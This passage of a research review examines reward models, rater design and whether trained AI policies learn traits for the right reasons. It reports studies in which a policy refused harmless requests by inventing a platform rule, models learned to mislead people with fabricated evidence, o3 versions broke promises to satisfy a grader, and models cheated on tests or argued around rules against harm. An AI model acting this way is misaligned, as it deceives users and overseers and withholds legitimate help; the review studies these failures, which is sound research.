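The reasons a judge writes may not have produced its verdict. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's written reasoning often justifies a biased decision instead of causing it. A judge could learn to mention the missing product name because experts mention such things, and still pick the winner for its emoji. Its rationale consistency would then be excellent even though it chose the winner for a bad reason. A judge might also respond to a mistake without listing it.

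Researchers can test a judge's stated reason by changing the feature it cites. If the stated reason is that the adverts lost because they left out the name, researchers can add the name and see whether the verdict becomes less one-sided. If they also vary the emoji independently, they have a crossed test, which can show the effect of each feature without relying on the judge's explanation.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an August 2026 study that trained a judge on unusually demanding ratings, also provides some indirect evidence. When Qwen 3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter language model, rated philosophical arguments, its error was 0.100 if it reasoned in writing first and 0.108 if it had to answer at once. For Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.050 and 0.065. Written reasoning helped, but each model kept most of its ability without it.

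### A judge trained on demanding ratings

The ratings come from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), which contains positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, along with 951 critiques of them. Questions on these subjects have no answer key, but the researchers argue that people can often judge an argument without settling the question it bears on. For example, someone undecided about utilitarianism can still see that an objection about infinite populations fails against a version that covers only finite ones.

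The raters scored how central the attacked point was, how well the attack succeeded, and whether the critique was correct and clear. They also noted how much of the critique was irrelevant and gave it an overall score. Rating a short critique took them between 5 and 15 minutes. They weren't told who or what had written it, though they could often guess. When two raters disagreed sharply, they discussed it and could add a revised rating. This rubric leaves raters little room to reward a critique for being soothing or to use the rating to teach the writer a lesson.

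One of the positions is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique's objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique opens with the same sentence and is very similar in style, but its objection is that the second premise contains the hidden "ought". It got 0.95, 1 and 1. Anthropic's Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 for strength and a perfect mark for correctness.

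*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trained Qwen 3.6-27B to predict the experts' overall marks as a single digit. The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways. To measure error, they compared every pair of critiques of the same position and penalised the judge for ranking a pair in the wrong order, with a larger penalty if the expert's marks were further apart. On critiques it hadn't seen, the trained judge beat the untrained one in all five splits and closed about half of the gap with Opus 4.8. Longer training on one split, with only 262 training critiques, reduced the error from 0.111 to 0.053.

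Most of the improvement was on junk critiques, meaning those the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. On one test set, the untrained judge gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of the junk written by language models and 10% of the junk written by people. After training, it gave no junk a score that high. The untrained judge may have been rewarding the fluent, confident style of AI writing. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* also offers another explanation. The dataset's builders had used AI judges to help choose its AI-written critiques, so the junk may include an unusual number that fool AI judges.

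Style could also explain the improvement. Cooper and colleagues warn that in their data the critiques by language models are disproportionately weak, while their own long critiques are almost always strong. A judge could therefore do well by recognising who wrote each critique. To test this, the researchers had the test critiques reworded. The trained judge kept its advantage and gave the reworded versions very similar marks to the originals. The results were less clear when the critiques were translated into Mandarin. The trained judge did worse than the untrained one in two of the five divisions, perhaps because training had stopped too early. The researchers accept that some superficial cue might survive rewording.

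These expert ratings fall short of an ideal judge's. One person, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so a judge that predicts her ratings also learns any blind spots she has. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also uses a single reference rater when it tests other models on the dataset. Nobody has yet reported training a policy against the judge, and its makers expect that a policy would find many ways to exploit it.

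### The test that is missing

Apparently no one has published a test of a reward model that varies apology and fault independently, whether with ordinary or idealised raters. The confidence experiment has a suitable design, but its raters were not idealised. The conceptual-reasoning judge has much better raters, but the rewording experiment deliberately varied only a critique's style, not its merit. So it remains unclear whether better ratings make a reward model more sensitive to the reasons that justify a trait, or only better at recognising the kinds of reply that good raters tend to like.

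The conceptual-reasoning data would be a reasonable starting point. Modesty is appropriate only when an objection is doubtful, and the experts have already marked which objections are doubtful and which are decisive. Researchers could take the two critiques of the argument about Aunt Dahlia, write each with and without "I may well be wrong about this", and have the trained judge score all four versions. If the phrase raised the score of the decisive objection as much as that of the mistaken one, the judge would be rewarding the phrase itself. The researchers would then have to show the same four versions to the experts, who might like the phrase just as much.

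## What do the outputs of models trained on such scores show?

Suppose a reward model passed the crossed test, so that an apology raised a reply's score after a real mistake and lowered it otherwise. A policy trained on its scores might acquire the rewarded trait and apologise when it had made a mistake. But it might instead learn to write replies that merely look like deserved apologies, or to please the scorer by apologising whenever an apology seemed likely to score well. All these policies would earn the same scores wherever the reward model judged correctly, so knowing why the reward model scores a reply highly doesn't tell us why the policy wrote it.

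Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, explains how an agent can be trained with reward without coming to seek it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a rewarded action, which needn't include any thought of reward. In his example, a person trains an AI agent by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens its routines for recognising rubbish and picking it up. Even if the agent later works out what the button does, it has no history of acting to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason why it would try to press the button itself.

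Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward needn't produce policies whose goal is reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes without producing creatures whose goal is to pass on genes. Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it, such as running to the right in CoinRun. Similarly, if users in training cited a source only when the chatbot was wrong, a policy might learn to apologise to anyone who cites a source.

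The policy's grounds could also be better than the reward model's. If a company uses a reward model based on Ben's labels to train a policy only on letters about lost parcels, the policy might still learn to connect apologies with lost parcels.

Turner accepts that reward can become a goal. He thinks some people care about it, and that training will strengthen thoughts of reward in an agent that already acts on them. He also concedes that training on many different tasks might favour such thoughts because they help with all of them, and that he hadn't analysed training that starts from a language model. Modern chatbots start from a language model and are trained on many tasks. His argument therefore shows that a reward-seeking policy isn't inevitable, but we need experiments to find out how likely one is.

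### Convincing without being correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a model more accurate or only more persuasive. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. One of their reward models was trained on the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two models. They then asked 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers from before and after training, giving them three minutes for each.

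After training, the share of answers that the judges approved rose by 9.4 percentage points, though the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the judges accepted 70.2% of its answers, up from 46.7%. The trained model had learned to quote selectively, invent evidence and make arguments that were consistent but untrue.

Giving raters more time didn't seem to help. Another reward model was trained on the judgements of people who had assessed arguments without a time limit, but acceptance of wrong answers still rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Removing the time limit is a modest step towards an idealised rater. The closest thing to an ideal judge was a group of three to five untimed readers whose combined answers set the standard of correctness. Wen and colleagues used that standard only to check the results.

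Other researchers later examined the code and found a simpler explanation. During training, the reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. They couldn't identify the right answer, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. The policy received only the first 482 tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000, and in roughly 87% of cases this wasn't enough to determine the answer. This resembles the case in which Anna labels apologies and the reward model can't detect mistakes, except that here the policy usually couldn't detect them either.

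The researchers gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Training then raised the policy's accuracy to about 70%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the policy did little better than guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They reran only the version with the Chatbot Arena reward model and used no human judges. The original team replied that they had withheld the story on purpose, to imitate a rater with no time to check a long text. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that a policy can learn to persuade when its scorer can't check the facts, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

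### A judge that reasons before scoring

Scorers that can reason at length create a different problem, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge, which scored replies from 0 to 9. The experiment treated its scores as correct by definition, so an ordinary AI rater stood in for an ideal one. They trained smaller judges, built on Alibaba's Qwen3, to predict these scores, and used the smaller judges to train three policies. The gold-standard judge then scored the policies' replies to 1,000 new prompts.

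Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring a reply, and others scored it immediately. Both kinds agreed closely with the gold standard on ordinary replies. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, an 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first reached 89.3, and a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored immediately reached 87.8.

Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges mostly earned nearly perfect scores from those judges, but their scores from the gold-standard judge eventually collapsed. Larger judges only delayed the collapse. Policies trained with the reasoning judges also earned increasingly high scores from the gold-standard judge, with a rapid rise after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

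One of these successful policies, built on Llama 3.1, refused harmless requests. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it cited a made-up platform rule against such writing and declared its refusal correct. The researchers inspected 100 examples and found the same strategy in all of them. The strategy also worked on another AI judge, GPT-4.1. On Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's creative writing to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put the policy above Gemini 2.5. The policies built on other models did less well on this benchmark.

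A refusal has appropriate grounds if the request is harmful or a real rule forbids it. This policy learned to invent grounds for its refusals. So even a reward model that is sensitive to grounds can give a high score to a response that only appears to have them. For example, a policy rewarded only for deserved apologies might falsely claim to have misread the user's question and apologise for that. The reward model might be unable to check the claim even with the whole conversation as input.

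The gold-standard judge's reasoning mattered as well as its scores. The reasoning judges that Liu and colleagues trained on the scores alone still agreed fairly well with the gold standard (85.1 and 86.0), but the policies trained with them earned low scores from it. Perhaps judges that learned its reasoning also acquired its weaknesses, so replies that earned undeserved high scores from them also did so from the gold standard. An ideal judge presumably wouldn't reward an invented rule, but the gold-standard judge did, and the smaller judges' high agreement with it on ordinary replies gave no warning of this.

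### Kind words about a bad cake

Researchers can learn what a policy's behaviour depends on by varying the possible reasons for it and observing the outputs. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to study praise, where being informative and being kind often conflict. In one scenario, a model reads that someone baked a cake and asked an expert how it tasted. The expert's real opinion is between one and five stars, and the model picks what the expert would say from eight options. People who want to be both kind and informative tend to call a one-star cake "not amazing", which spares the baker's feelings but still hints that the cake was bad.

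To analyse the choices, the researchers used a formula that Yoon and others had developed for human politeness. The probability of saying u when the real opinion is s is proportional to

exp( α [ ω_inf U_inf(u, s) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u) ] )

U_inf measures how well the words convey the speaker's real opinion, U_soc how pleasant they are to hear, and U_pre how well they convey the balance of honesty and kindness she wants to project. The three ω's are the weights she gives these aims, and α measures how reliably she picks the best option.

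Only U_inf depends on how good the cake was. Take the log-odds of saying "amazing" rather than "not amazing" about a five-star cake, and subtract the same log-odds for a one-star cake. The other terms cancel, which leaves

α ω_inf { [ U_inf(amazing, 5) − U_inf(not amazing, 5) ] − [ U_inf(amazing, 1) − U_inf(not amazing, 1) ] }

This applies the crossed test to a policy's outputs, with the quality of the cake as the grounds for praise. A speaker who gave no weight to information would praise good and bad cakes equally, just as Ben favours deserved and needless apologies equally.

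Murthy and colleagues fitted the formula to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They also estimated the balance each model seemed to project, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure informativeness. Models that reasoned briefly before answering scored 0.23 higher than those that didn't. When the researchers told the models to make people feel good, the fitted weights were high for seeming kind but low for being informative and for how pleasant the words were to hear. The researchers associate this pattern with sycophancy.

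The researchers also followed eight training runs that combined two base models, two training methods and two sets of ratings, neither of which came from idealised raters. Models trained on ratings from Anthropic's crowdworkers ended up giving more weight to kindness. Those trained on UltraFeedback, a set of AI-generated ratings that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, gave more weight to information. But the base model seemed to matter more than the ratings, much as Christian and colleagues found for reward models.

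These weights summarise a pattern of choices, and different motives can produce the same pattern. A model that criticised bad cakes because criticism scored well could have the same weights as one that criticised them because they were bad.

### Changing what a model believes about its scores

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a method that can separate such motives. They changed what a model believed about its scorer, which they call the grader, and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. They work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

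The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that treated certain claims as true. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but capable models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how AI models respond, so a model couldn't just copy behaviour it had read about.

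Early trials had a problem. A model that learns that the grader likes a particular style of code may adopt it because it infers that users like it too. The researchers solved this by setting the grader against another authority. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of a copy's replies that use style f, the measure is

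gap = R(grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, users prefer f)

The gap is positive if the model's outputs reflect the grader's preferences, negative if they reflect users' preferences and zero if they reflect neither. The researchers usually convert the rates to log-odds before subtracting, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% can't move much further.

To check the method, they trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly showed which authority each model had learned to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes another check, on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. That version's average gap in the grader's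 favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The most striking results, on honesty, come from an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, taken from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't finish the job without it. One copy of each version had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse.

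| Version of o3 | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise mainly after reading documents that said the grader rewards honesty. Documents that said the grader rewards finishing changed little, since the model had broken its promise about as often before reading any documents. Nearly all of the gap between the two conditions therefore came from the honesty documents.

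In the programming tasks, the models also sided with the grader more often, on average, as training progressed, while their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues expect this trend to continue because attending to the grader helps in many kinds of task, a possibility Turner conceded. The models' written reasoning only partly revealed this tendency. In tests designed to expose it, the two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in about 30% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in about 40%.

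These results come from unreleased versions of o3, mostly on programming tasks. The grader in the documents scored code automatically, so no idealised rater was involved. The method also doesn't show whether a model pursues high scores for their own sake or for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

### Does it apologise for the fault or for the score?

The same method could show why a policy apologises. Suppose its reward model had rewarded only deserved apologies. Researchers could make two copies of the policy and teach them opposite beliefs. The first would learn that graders like chatbots to apologise whenever a user objects, while developers want them never to apologise. The second would learn the reverse. Researchers would then run both copies through the London conversation, once with a real mistake and once without. The table gives invented rates for three possible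 policies. Each cell shows how often the policy apologises after a mistake, then how often it apologises without one.

| What the policy responds to | Before the documents | Believes that graders like apologies | Believes that graders dislike apologies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own mistakes | 90%, 5% | 90%, 5% | 90%, 5% |
| The grader's preferences | 90%, 5% | 90%, 90% | 5%, 5% |
| The developers' wishes | 90%, 5% | 5%, 5% | 90%, 90% |

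All three policies would do equally well on an ordinary crossed test. Only the policy that responds to its mistakes has the trait for the right reasons, and this difference appears only when the beliefs change. Real policies would probably show a mixture. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, with or without idealised raters.

If the beliefs made no difference, researchers would still have to rule out that the documents had not fully instilled them. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that documents could convince a model that cheating for reward was compatible with good conduct, well enough that it defended this view even in a debate. But once the model had learned to cheat, its misconduct still spread to other tasks. A model may likewise say that graders dislike apologies without acting on it.

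### Rewarding the opposite of a trait

Researchers can also test how firmly a policy holds a trait by rewarding it for doing the opposite. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution that told it to be honest, avoid harm, never game a test, and favour America and certain cheeses. Another AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated answers against the constitution. The researchers then rewarded some models for answering harmful requests and others for cheating on programming tasks.

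The models learned to do both, though the earlier training slowed the rise in harmful answers. Traits that the new rewards didn't target often survived. Models that had learned to answer harmful requests hardly lied more than before, whereas the original model lied more after the same training. Models that had learned to cheat in programming still cheated on written tasks only about half as often as the original model. The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived, but the preference for America often faded.

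*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a theory of why training on one kind of conduct can affect others. The theory is that a language model first learns to imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If so, a reward model that favours needless apologies might also make the assistant submissive in other ways. But Khursheed and colleagues' results suggest that this needn't happen, since their models learned to break one rule while largely keeping others.

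When models trained on a constitution gave harmful answers, their written reasoning argued that their rules didn't apply in 92% of cases, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training. The models had retained the rules, but the new rewards had trained them to find ways around them. A policy's explanation of why it apologised could be equally unreliable.

The researchers also tested whether the reasons a constitution gives matter. One version gave no reasons for its rules, and another told the model to obey them because the constitution said so. The last version based the other rules on American interests. For example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. When asked about their choices, models trained on the last two versions cited the reasons they had learned. But these reasons had little effect on which traits survived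 or how often the models argued their way around the rule against harm.

Khursheed and colleagues trained only one small model, and only once for each constitution. They note that other researchers have found that explaining rules can improve how well a model applies them. America's lead in AI is also only an instrumental benefit of avoiding harm. None of the versions relied on the obvious reason for the rule, that harm hurts people, so the experiment doesn't show whether a trait would survive better if the model had learned it along with the appropriate reasons for it.

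## What should raters be asked?

A reward model's scores depend on the question its raters were asked. Rewording that question is usually easier than finding better raters or building a better reward model. In the London case, where a chatbot apologises for a correct answer, a good question would lead the rater to reward an apology only if the chatbot had done something wrong.

### What would a virtuous person do?

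The most ambitious proposal comes from Mizumoto, Udengaard and their colleagues, who want to train AI on people's judgements about an ideally virtuous person. They call their project iVAIS, short for "ideally virtuous AI system", and describe the method in a proposal titled *iVAIS*. It distinguishes four questions that people might answer about a moral problem in a story:

1. Is the protagonist's action morally permissible or correct?
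2. What would you do?
3. What ought you to do?
4. What would an ideally virtuous person do?

The project's members think it very unlikely that developers have collected answers to the last question. They also expect ordinary people to answer it more clearly than the other questions.

The researchers plan to have language models write moral scenarios, ask people what an ideally virtuous person would do in each one, and train an open-source model on the answers. This model then gives several responses to each scenario. Raters give every response a "virtuosity score", for example from −10 to 10, and a reward model learns to predict the scores. To check whether the model does what it says it would do, the researchers ask what advice it would give to someone in a certain situation, then write to it as that person. They train it to reduce any difference between the two scores. Finally, two copies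 of the model play an "Ethics Game", in which one tries to trick the other into acting unethically. They swap roles and repeat the game until the trickster can no longer score above about +2.

The project requires a single score for virtue, with accuracy and usefulness counting only as parts of it. Developers often score those two separately. In the proposal's example, an inaccurate answer scores −0.2, a merely accurate or useful one +0.2, and a sincere, sympathetic and valuable one +0.8. Scores like these would do little to discourage the needless apology. A reply that repeats that the capital is London and adds a warm "sorry" is accurate and sounds sympathetic, so it could score close to the top.

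None of the four questions is about whether an apology is merited. Most people would presumably say that the chatbot may apologise, and many would apologise in its place. If they imagine an ideally virtuous person as tactful, their answers to the fourth question will favour the apology too.

The evidence for the fourth question is thin. Mizumoto, Karekar and colleagues, in *Conceptual Limitations of Current AI Safety Approaches and Virtue Ethics*, compared how long people took to judge the same scenarios when asked about a virtuous person, about the morally correct action or about themselves. They conclude that judging moral correctness is more complex and indirect than imagining a virtuous person. But people might answer quickly because they haven't checked the facts. *AI safety requires a shift to character-based, virtue-centered alignment* reports that intuitions about virtue proved "more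 robust and stable" in preliminary studies, but gives no data.

By mid-September 2026, Mizumoto, who leads the project, had posted no results from training a model. The only other early finding is that almost all the language models that wrote the scenarios tended to set them in places such as war zones, hospitals, workplaces and homes. A quarrel over a capital city may therefore not come up often.

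### A direction or a definition?

Critics of iVAIS object that the virtuosity score is just another proxy, a measurable substitute for what the developers want, and that a policy trained to maximise it may learn to seem virtuous instead of being virtuous. Mizumoto replies that the score isn't a substitute for anything, because it approximates people's overall judgement of virtue. If optimising the score led to bad behaviour, he says, that would only show that the signal had failed. This reply seems to rename the problem, because any approximation is wrong in places and a policy can exploit those errors.

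The project's members have a better reply, that the score gives training a direction but doesn't define virtue. Similarly, praising a child for being brave helps her understand bravery more fully, but doesn't define bravery as whatever earns praise. The members believe that language models already have a rudimentary concept of virtue, like a beginner who confuses courage with rashness, and that training will develop it. If so, the score can be inexact, as long as it points training in the right direction across enough varied cases.

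That is a fair answer to the complaint that the project reduces virtue to a number. It answers the worry about grounds only if raters' errors are random and so mostly cancel out. If most raters think a virtuous person would apologise to a user who wrongly insists that London isn't the UK's capital, the score rewards the wrong response in every such case. Collecting more ratings will then only make the policy apologise more, without teaching it what apologies are for.

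The project's members also argue that a model that acts humbly only to win trust isn't humble, so a hidden aim of this kind shows that training hasn't yet produced the character they want. That is true, but a rater who reads only the reply can't see the aim. They suggest checking for hidden aims by asking the model to compare situations in which deceit would and wouldn't be discovered. This might expose a flatterer, because it varies what the model stands to gain. But a model that sincerely apologised to everyone would pass, since the test doesn't vary whether an apology is deserved.

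One reader asked why the label "action of a virtuous character" should work better than "acceptable action". Mizumoto answered that developers would need endless rules to say what is acceptable in every situation, whereas people and language models can apply the concept of a virtuous person to situations nobody foresaw. This could be an advantage if people apply the concept well.

### Teaching raters to judge differently

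Developers can change how people judge without changing what they value. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a delivery game much like the one Knox and colleagues used to test their regret theory. All the participants learned how many points each event was worth. The researchers then tried to get some of them to judge a clip by the points earned in it and others by how good the driver's decisions were.

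In one experiment, people saw either each clip's points or its regret, which measures how far the decisions fell short of the best ones. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but their choices moved towards whichever they saw. Developers couldn't normally show these numbers, because calculating them requires the true rewards they are trying to learn.

As a more practical approach, the researchers also taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and let them practise with feedback. Ten people in each group then judged 50 pairs of clips. Both trained groups followed the standard they had learned more closely than an untrained group (p < 0.01). The reward functions learned from people who judged decisions also led to near-optimal driving more often, while those learned from people who counted points did comparatively badly.

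The training didn't transfer reliably to a new task. People learned a standard in the delivery game and then judged clips of a spaceship. Those who had learned to count points still did so, but those who had learned to judge decisions followed that standard no better than untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the second group was tired from learning a harder standard and then a new game. In a further experiment, the researchers changed only the question, normally "Which path do you prefer?" This also made people follow the intended standard more closely, but the effect was significant only for some standards in some settings.

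Rewording the guidelines may therefore achieve less than giving raters practice and feedback. A developer could have them practise on pairs of replies in which the chatbot's mistake, or lack of one, is obvious. But the players of the delivery game knew exactly what counted as success, and nobody can give raters such feedback on apologies until the developer has decided when an apology is deserved. Practice with apologies also may not help raters judge modesty.

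Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite Treiman and others (2024 and 2025), who found that people often adjust their judgements when they believe they are training a system, and sometimes override their own view to teach it a norm. So some real people act much like the rater who picks a needless apology to make a chatbot more modest.

Developers can also change what raters believe about the system's abilities, which had a small effect on ratings in the driving experiment by Dandekar and colleagues. Accurate information about those abilities might help raters who want to teach a system what it can actually do, but it could easily mislead raters who are judging apologies. Raters who are told that the chatbot is often wrong may assume it was wrong about London, and those who are told it is nearly always right may miss a real mistake. Developers would do better to tell raters whether the particular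 answer was right, though someone would then have to check every answer.

### Judging with hindsight

A rater judging whether advice is helpful must predict what will happen if the user follows it, and the advice itself can distort her prediction. A shopping chatbot that falsely claims a television has 8K resolution may get a high rating because the customer hasn't yet taken the television home. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing the rater the outcome first. A language model simulates what the customer buys and how it turns out, and the rater then judges the conversation. The simulation of the outcome can leave out the chatbot's claims about the product, so false claims don't make the outcome look better.

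The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.1 model both to simulate outcomes and to rate the conversations. They trained some chatbots on ratings given immediately and others on ratings given with hindsight. They scored the real benefit to the customer as −1 for buying something that lacked a required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest price. With immediate ratings, simulated customers became more satisfied as training went on, but their average benefit fell below zero. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and benefit both rose.

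In a further study, 200 people recruited online shopped with one of two trained chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

Rating replies with hindsight has stronger evidence behind it than any other change to ratings discussed here, because real people benefited. The training also seemed to carry over to other tasks. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the model trained with hindsight scored 0.667, compared with 0.685 for the original model and 0.700 for the one trained on immediate ratings. Still, these were small chatbots, an AI provided the ratings that trained them, and shopping has an unusually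 clear standard of success. The two chatbots in the human study also learned directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model, though simulations that used one gave similar results. The main drawback is that developers must simulate an outcome for every reply. Liang and colleagues admit that longer and more complicated chains of events would need more elaborate simulations.

The advice that raters should ignore consequences is compatible with hindsight, because it concerns the consequences of the rating, such as training a more modest policy. RLHS shows raters only the consequences of the reply, so they can use hindsight without choosing ratings to teach the model.

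Asking raters to judge with hindsight causes a conflict if the developer wants to know whether a reply was merited. A chatbot may recommend a restaurant on excellent evidence, only for the chef to fall ill that night. A rater who knows this might mark the advice down, even though it was sound. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a version of their game in which tunnels send the van to a random place, possibly onto a sheep. One clip has the better outcome while another shows the better decisions, so a rater who judges by results will choose differently from one who judges the driving.

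Developers can deal with bad luck by simulating many outcomes and averaging the ratings, but that wouldn't settle the London case. If the user calms down and never needs to know the capital again, a rater who sees this will conclude that the apology worked. The rater will mark the apology down if it makes the user doubt the answer and write "Edinburgh" in a quiz. The apology is undeserved in both cases, so hindsight corrects a rater's liking for needless apologies only when the simulation includes some harm they cause.

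### Ratings without opinions

All these proposals assume that raters have an opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no view, and may give a quite different answer months later.

The researchers looked through two public datasets for people who had rated the same or very similar items more than once. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot replies, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

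In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, a person gave different ratings to exactly the same exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of these to the person having no real preference, as when somebody rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In 14 cases they thought the person had made up a preference on the spot. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like carelessness or confusion, and only one looked like a genuine but unsettled opinion. These labels depend partly on the researchers' view of which topics people can have opinions about, so they are less certain than the inconsistency itself.

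Random answers would weaken the effect of grounds on a reward model's scores but wouldn't reverse it. Anna, for example, values a deserved apology at +1 and a needless one at −1. If she answered a fifth of the questions by tossing a coin, she would choose deserved apologies in 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 68.5% of pairs instead of 73.1%. A reward model that can detect mistakes would then learn premiums of about +0.78 and −0.78, and the result of the crossed test would fall from 2 to about 1.55.

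In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged prompts to be 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency wasn't random. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters may have been more accurate or only stricter, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether removing the least consistent ones would produce better reward models.

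The researchers propose four checks: repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, and comparing a person's answers to related items. They think even a small set of repeated items would be informative, so the checks needn't be expensive. The checks could also test the claim that intuitions about virtue are especially stable. The iVAIS project would only have to ask the same people twice, and it might find that few of them have a settled view of how a virtuous person would behave as a chatbot.

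Consistency doesn't show that a rater has good grounds. Ben, who likes every apology because it calms users, would pass all four checks. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly acknowledge that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" will look perfectly reliable. To tell raters like Ben from raters like Anna, developers need pairs in which the chatbot did nothing wrong. About 20 would usually be enough.

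Developers could then stop using Ben's ratings or give him more training. This seems reasonable if they want to know whether apologies are deserved, but if they want to know what a community regards as good manners, they would be discarding the opinions they set out to collect.

### Three instructions from philosophy

The arguments about the wrong kind of reason suggest three more instructions for raters. None of the experiments above tested these instructions on people rating chatbots, so only argument supports them.

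Developers could tell raters to disregard the effects of their ratings. This instruction is aimed at people who rate in order to teach the model, and it adds only one sentence to the guidelines. Research by Treiman and others suggests that some people do rate this way, but not that an instruction would stop them. A rater who thinks chatbots are arrogant may feel that teaching one modesty matters more than following the guidelines.

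Developers could ask raters to **rate merit and benefit separately**. One scale would record whether the apology was called for, and the other how it would make the user feel. Ben could then report that an apology is soothing without implying that it is deserved. Rating would take longer, and a rater's liking for a reply might still influence both scores. Developers would also have to decide what to do with the two scores. If they give the needless apology −1 for merit and +1 for benefit and add them, it scores the same as a plain reply. The iVAIS project would reject the separation, because its members believe that people judge character as a whole.

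Finally, developers could ask raters **whether they would still approve if the benefit were absent**. Ben would have to admit that he wouldn't approve of an apology that left the user just as angry. But the question can mislead when the benefit is what makes a trait good. For example, brevity would be pointless if it saved nobody any time, but it is still good when it does save time. Raters may also make up their answers on the spot, because they have to imagine an unusual situation.

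Raters might find the question easier if they didn't have to imagine anything. Developers could borrow from RLHS and show some raters a conversation in which the apology calms the user, and others the same conversation except that the user stays angry. If the second group approves of the apology much less, the raters were mostly responding to its effect.

The table shows which motives for choosing the needless apology each instruction would expose, assuming that raters follow it honestly.

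| Why the rater chooses the apology | Disregard the effects of your rating | Rate merit and benefit separately | Would you approve without the benefit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It calms the user | No | Yes | Yes |
| It will teach the chatbot modesty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People in her town always say sorry | No | Only if she can tell custom from merit | No |
| She thinks London isn't the capital | No | No | No |

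No instruction about reasons helps the rater in the last row, who is simply wrong about the capital.

### An instruction for apologies

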